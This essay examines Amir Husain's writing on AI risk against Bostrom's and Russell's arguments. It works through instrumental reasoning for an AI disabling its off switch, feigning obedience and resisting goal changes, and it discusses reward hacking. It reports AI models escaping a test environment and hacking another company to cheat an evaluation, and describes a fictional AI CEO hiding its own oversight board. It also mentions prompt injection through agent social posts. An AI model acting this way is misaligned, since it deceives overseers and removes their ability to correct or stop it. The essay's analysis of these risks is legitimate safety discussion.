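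The last point is serious, and it counts against giving up automated defences unilaterally. But Phalanx is a poor model for hyperwar, because it is tolerable only because of its limits. In the magazine Force India, Husain and Allen expect "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war requires. Explainable AI would help engineers beforehand and investigators afterwards, but it would not help a commander who has no time to read an explanation during the fighting.

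Automated systems can set each other off quickly, as they have in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Two navies at war have no authority above them that could impose a pause. They could agree on a safeguard beforehand, such as keeping automated weapons a certain distance apart, but that would depend on restraint between rivals. Husain, whose company sold AI to the military, doubts such restraint is possible.

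### What a near-term ranking leaves open

Even if Husain ranked the near-term dangers correctly, the later danger from general AI could still be large. General AI did not exist when he wrote, so it could hardly harm anyone in the near term, whereas tyrants and narrow AI already existed. His ranking was therefore almost certain to be right, and Musk and Hawking could have accepted it. In a 2016 speech, Hawking listed autonomous weapons and new tools of oppression as dangers alongside an AI with a will of its own.

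"Greater risk" can also mean more likely or more harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse has a 10 per cent chance of killing 10 million people, and a rogue AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. Misuse is ten times as likely, but its expected death toll is 1 million, compared with 80 million for the rogue AI.

Husain could answer that the second probability is a guess, while the record of tyrants is long and well documented. He could add that work on the nearer danger also reduces the later one. To spread, a rogue AI would have to break into other computers, and a software library with no memory errors would resist its attacks just as it resists a human criminal's. This is a good reason to start with computer security, but security work alone is not enough, because a proof about software does not stop a system from persuading or deceiving the people who run it.

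Husain compared a tyrant using narrow AI with a rogue general AI, but newer technology has also blurred the distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, far broader than the chess programs he used to explain narrow AI, and a tyrant could use the same abilities that the model could use if it ignored its instructions. In July 2026, Fortune reported OpenAI's admission that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The AI Security Institute disclosed the same year that AI agents in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Neither case was misuse in Husain's sense, because the people running the tests had not asked for the attacks.

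## Whether machines with goals of their own would threaten humanity

In the last part of *The Sentient Machine*, Husain looks forward to machines that choose their own goals. He writes that within the next hundred years people will have created "another form of self-directed intelligence", something the universe took 13.82 billion years to do. He defines sentience as the ability to pick out a "me" separate from everything else and to give that self a purpose. His definition leaves out the capacity to feel, which is what most people mean by the word, so a machine that felt nothing could still be sentient in his sense.

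Husain thinks machines may become better than people at setting goals. In the future, he writes, "the greatest intent and goal-setting might well be done by computers". Hawking listed an AI whose will conflicts with ours among AI's dangers, but Husain sees self-directed machines as an achievement.

It is less clear how much freedom Husain would give machines. Quional, in *Book Review*, reads him as urging people to develop AI fully, let it evolve "its own will and purpose", and accept it as a logical extension of human evolution. On this reading, AI is our successor as well as our collaborator, and may help humanity reach beyond Earth. Husain's own words partly support this. In a passage that a reader copied out on Goodreads, he says we can welcome AI as "the next stage in our human story", but he then calls it one more stepping-stone in the pursuit of knowledge, which sounds more like an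 aid to people than their heir. Elsewhere he writes that we cannot stop technology and "can only hope to direct it toward better purposes", which conflicts with letting machines form their own purposes. It is therefore safer to treat the idea that machines should succeed us as Quional's interpretation than as Husain's stated view.

Musk has moved closer to the view that Quional describes. He used to warn that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for machine superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now says that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He is still concerned about safety, so people can hope for such machines without believing they will be harmless.

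### From almost any goal to self-preservation

Husain sees no inherent reason why an autonomous intelligence would come to want to eradicate its creators. Nick Bostrom could agree and still be alarmed, because the danger he describes in *Superintelligence* does not require a machine to want this.

Bostrom's argument combines two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a system could be extremely good at pursuing a goal that any person would think pointless. The second is that some means are useful for almost any goal. A system will usually achieve more of its goal if it stays in operation, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and gains resources. For example, a chess program trained only to win learns to protect its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win.

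His best-known illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it estimates that it will make a million paperclips in the next year if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off today, and that there is a 10 per cent chance they will. That chance reduces its expected output by 100,000 paperclips. If disabling the switch takes effort that could have made 1,000 paperclips, the machine can expect to make 99,000 more by disabling it.

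The machine also has a reason to stop its owners from changing its goal to making staples, since it would then make fewer paperclips. It has a reason to acquire steel, electricity and computers without limit, because more of them mean more paperclips. If it can foresee that its owners would object, it does better to seem obedient until they can no longer stop it. In the end people come to harm because they might interfere and because they are using materials that could become paperclips. None of this requires the machine to hate anyone or to be sentient, in Husain's sense or the usual one.

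Telling the machine to stop at a million paperclips may not solve the problem. Bostrom points out that it could never completely rule out a counting error, so it might keep building equipment to check.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, makes the same argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot sent to get coffee. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he writes, so the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In a review of the book, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) notes that Russell also rejects the claim that AI will be free of destructive emotions as long as nobody builds them in. He argues that leaving emotions out does not help, because the reason to resist being switched off comes from the task. Dihal thinks that catastrophic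 global warming or a world war is a much greater risk to the next generation, and that only a few people should work on superintelligence. This view about priorities does not show a mistake in Russell's reasoning.

The argument is more questionable where it assumes that a machine would plan far ahead and pursue one goal without limit. Living things do not behave like that. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Tad Friend in *How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?*, says an organism "doesn't pursue a single goal, but instead follows rules of thumb", which people experience as feelings such as hunger and compassion. An AI that learned from human writing might also end up with a mixture of habits, including a reluctance to deceive people or steal. It might then leave its off switch alone even when disabling it would help with its task.

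Bostrom shows what a relentless planner would have reason to do, but not that engineers will build one. Companies do have a reason to make their systems more like one, because customers will pay for a system that works on a task for days and finds ways around obstacles.

### Husain's reasons for calm

Husain told WhoWhatWhy that science fiction probably has ten dystopian outcomes for every good one, because dystopias make good stories. According to one of the book's critics on Goodreads, one of its main points is that we should not think of AI as if it were human. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to want revenge, but the paperclip machine is dangerous because it is unlike a person. It has no sympathy for anyone and never stops making paperclips. For the same reason, as Friend points out, a machine that surpasses us may not be grateful to us for inventing it.

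Another Goodreads reviewer, Mal Warwick, credits Husain with explaining that intelligent machines will not think as people do. Such a machine, Warwick writes, can search all the possible solutions to a problem and find one any human observer would think unlikely. That is useful in medicine or engineering, but it can also produce solutions nobody wants. Friend describes a 2018 paper that collected examples from programs that could adjust themselves. Researchers wanted virtual creatures to develop good ways of walking and jumping, but some somersaulted or pole-vaulted instead. A program for repairing bugs "fixed" them by short-circuiting the software it was meant to repair. These results were harmless, but the paperclip machine goes wrong in the same way, by doing what its score rewards instead of what people meant.

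Husain also argues that once machines do people's work, people will still have a purpose as creators and seekers of knowledge. This may comfort someone who fears being useless, but it assumes that people will still be alive and free to pursue knowledge. Knowledge is also no safer a goal than paperclips if a machine pursues it without limit. A machine built to learn as much as possible could use more telescopes, computers and electricity, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off during an experiment.

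His call for research on safe AI does address Bostrom's argument. That research might produce something like the machines Russell wants engineers to build, whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences but which are uncertain what those preferences are.

Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Showing the owner the plan and letting the owner switch it off is worth 6 points on average, because the owner will stop the plan if it would do harm. The robot therefore does best by not disabling its off switch.

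This depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking, and would do better to go ahead if asking took any time. It also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 10*e* points. Once the owner is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot does better to act without asking. A superintelligent machine might think people at least that unreliable about plans they cannot follow. Explainable AI, which Husain also recommends, would help here, because owners make fewer mistakes about plans they understand. But engineers train a modern AI model and then try to find out what goals it has learned, rather than writing its goals down. They would therefore need a way to train this uncertainty into the model and check that it was there.

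Husain names Bostrom among the people sounding the alarm, so he knew the argument's source, but readers and reviewers who describe his book do not report an answer to it. The critic who listed his main points complains that Husain does not understand why anyone regards AI as an existential threat. Another Goodreads reader, Nicole Conser, who was new to the subject, came away thinking that because people can know little, they can do little to make sure that sentient machines have our interests in mind. Husain himself is less gloomy and thinks researchers can make progress on safety even without a public debate. He ranks tyrants with narrow AI above a rogue general AI as a near-term danger, but this does not explain what would keep the general AI from going wrong.

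### What models learn from their grades

Someone gave Bostrom's machine its goal, but a model can also learn a goal that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do the tasks well or to get high scores, and it is hard to tell which because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

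A high score can give a system the same reasons for action as any other goal, though preferring a high score is a long way from seizing power to get one. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, they were treating access to another company's computers as a means to a better result. Nobody had told them to do this, and the episode can be explained without assuming they had a sense of self.

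Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, described a more worrying possibility in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). A model might come to seek influence, and do well in training only because good scores help it gain it. Its developers might then see nothing wrong until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating.

In 2018, Husain offered the reassurance that general AI was not close. That matters because a system too weak to take control is safe whatever its goals are, but this protection shrinks as models become more capable.

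None of this shows that extinction is likely. According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The Hugging Face attack suggests that alignment is not easy, because the models did something their developers had not asked for, but it does not show whether a much more capable model could overthrow humanity.

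### How soon general AI might come

When Husain was writing, a century was a cautious but not eccentric estimate. Friend reports that AI experts in a 2017 survey converged on 2047 for general AI. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell loosely guessed that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Dihal recounts that Russell reminded everyone this was off the record, but that the *Daily Telegraph* published it less than two hours later with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. Husain has good reason to complain about how newspapers cover the subject.

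When Husain said general AI was not close, AI programs each worked in a single domain. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have since gone well beyond that. General AI could arrive early without contradicting his prediction, since any date this century falls within his hundred years. But an early arrival would leave much less time for the safety research he recommends, and in 2018 he did not say how quickly that research had to succeed.

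### A machine as chief executive

Husain discusses the dangers more in his later writing. According to the publisher's description of *The Cybernetic Society* (Husain, 2025), he sees AI as "our equal partner" and no longer as a tool, and finds great potential and danger in this. Publishers Weekly calls him "cautiously optimistic" and says he gives equal weight to the pitfalls and benefits of autonomous technology. The pitfalls include the "bone-chilling" autonomous drones and ground vehicles in use in Ukraine and Gaza, and unanswered questions about the privacy of brain implants.

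He also describes in more detail what working for a machine would be like. In an excerpt from the book, Husain (2025) imagines a genetics company called NeuralTech in 2035. A general AI called the central intelligence core runs the company and manages every employee directly. It needs no middle managers because, unlike a human boss, it can keep up with any number of people. It notices when employees are losing motivation, keeps their secrets and finds them more interesting work. The company grows quickly and moves into one industry after another.

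Three months after NeuralTech goes public, a group of investors betting that its share price will fall accuses it of acting against the human interest. The core has predicted this and has already set up an ethics board of people and machines to oversee its own decisions. It has kept the board secret because announcing it earlier would have had less effect. The day after the attack, it reveals the board, the critics look foolish, and it starts preparing for the next attack.

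Husain tells this as a success story, but the core behaves much as Bostrom would predict. It gains resources, defends the company against people who want to hold it back, and hides information until revealing it is most useful. Husain calls the board that oversees the core independent, but the core created it and decided when to do so and when outsiders would hear of it. None of this need do any harm if the core's goals are good, but if they are not, the same skills would make it very hard to stop.

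After the story, which is not a forecast, Husain defends only the idea that a company of people and machines could do without layers of management. He compares it with the chip company Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had about twenty direct reports in 2021. But he also asks whether something like NeuralTech is about to emerge "whether we like it or not". This is the same inevitability he argued for in 2018, except that a machine is now in charge.

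In 2018 Husain called the fear of killer machines "Terminator-like", but in early 2026 he wrote a *Forbes* column headlined "An Agent Revolt: Moltbook Is Not A Good Idea". Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Many such agents can read their owners' email and files, so hidden instructions in a stranger's post might lead an agent to disclose that data.

### Whether safety research will be ready in time

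Husain and the alignment researchers agree that safety research is necessary and needs more money. He told WhoWhatWhy that he wished policymakers would support it too.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, sees a problem with this shared remedy. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This could happen because a model that reliably does what its users want is also a better product, and the money it earns pays for a more powerful one. Nielsen also thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that superintelligence would give, and that it would make dangerous technologies much easier to create. If he is right, solving alignment would not be enough, because an obedient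 superintelligence could still help someone do enormous harm.

Husain disagrees with many alignment researchers about timing. Suppose researchers need 15 more years to make general AI safe. If general AI is 80 years away, they can finish long before anyone needs the results, and Husain's advice to get involved and shape the technology is sufficient. If it is two years away, they will finish 13 years too late unless they work much faster or AI companies slow down. Russell signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Husain expects such restraint to fail because rivals would carry on, so he has to rely on researchers finishing in time. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, he offered no plan in case general AI arrives before they do.
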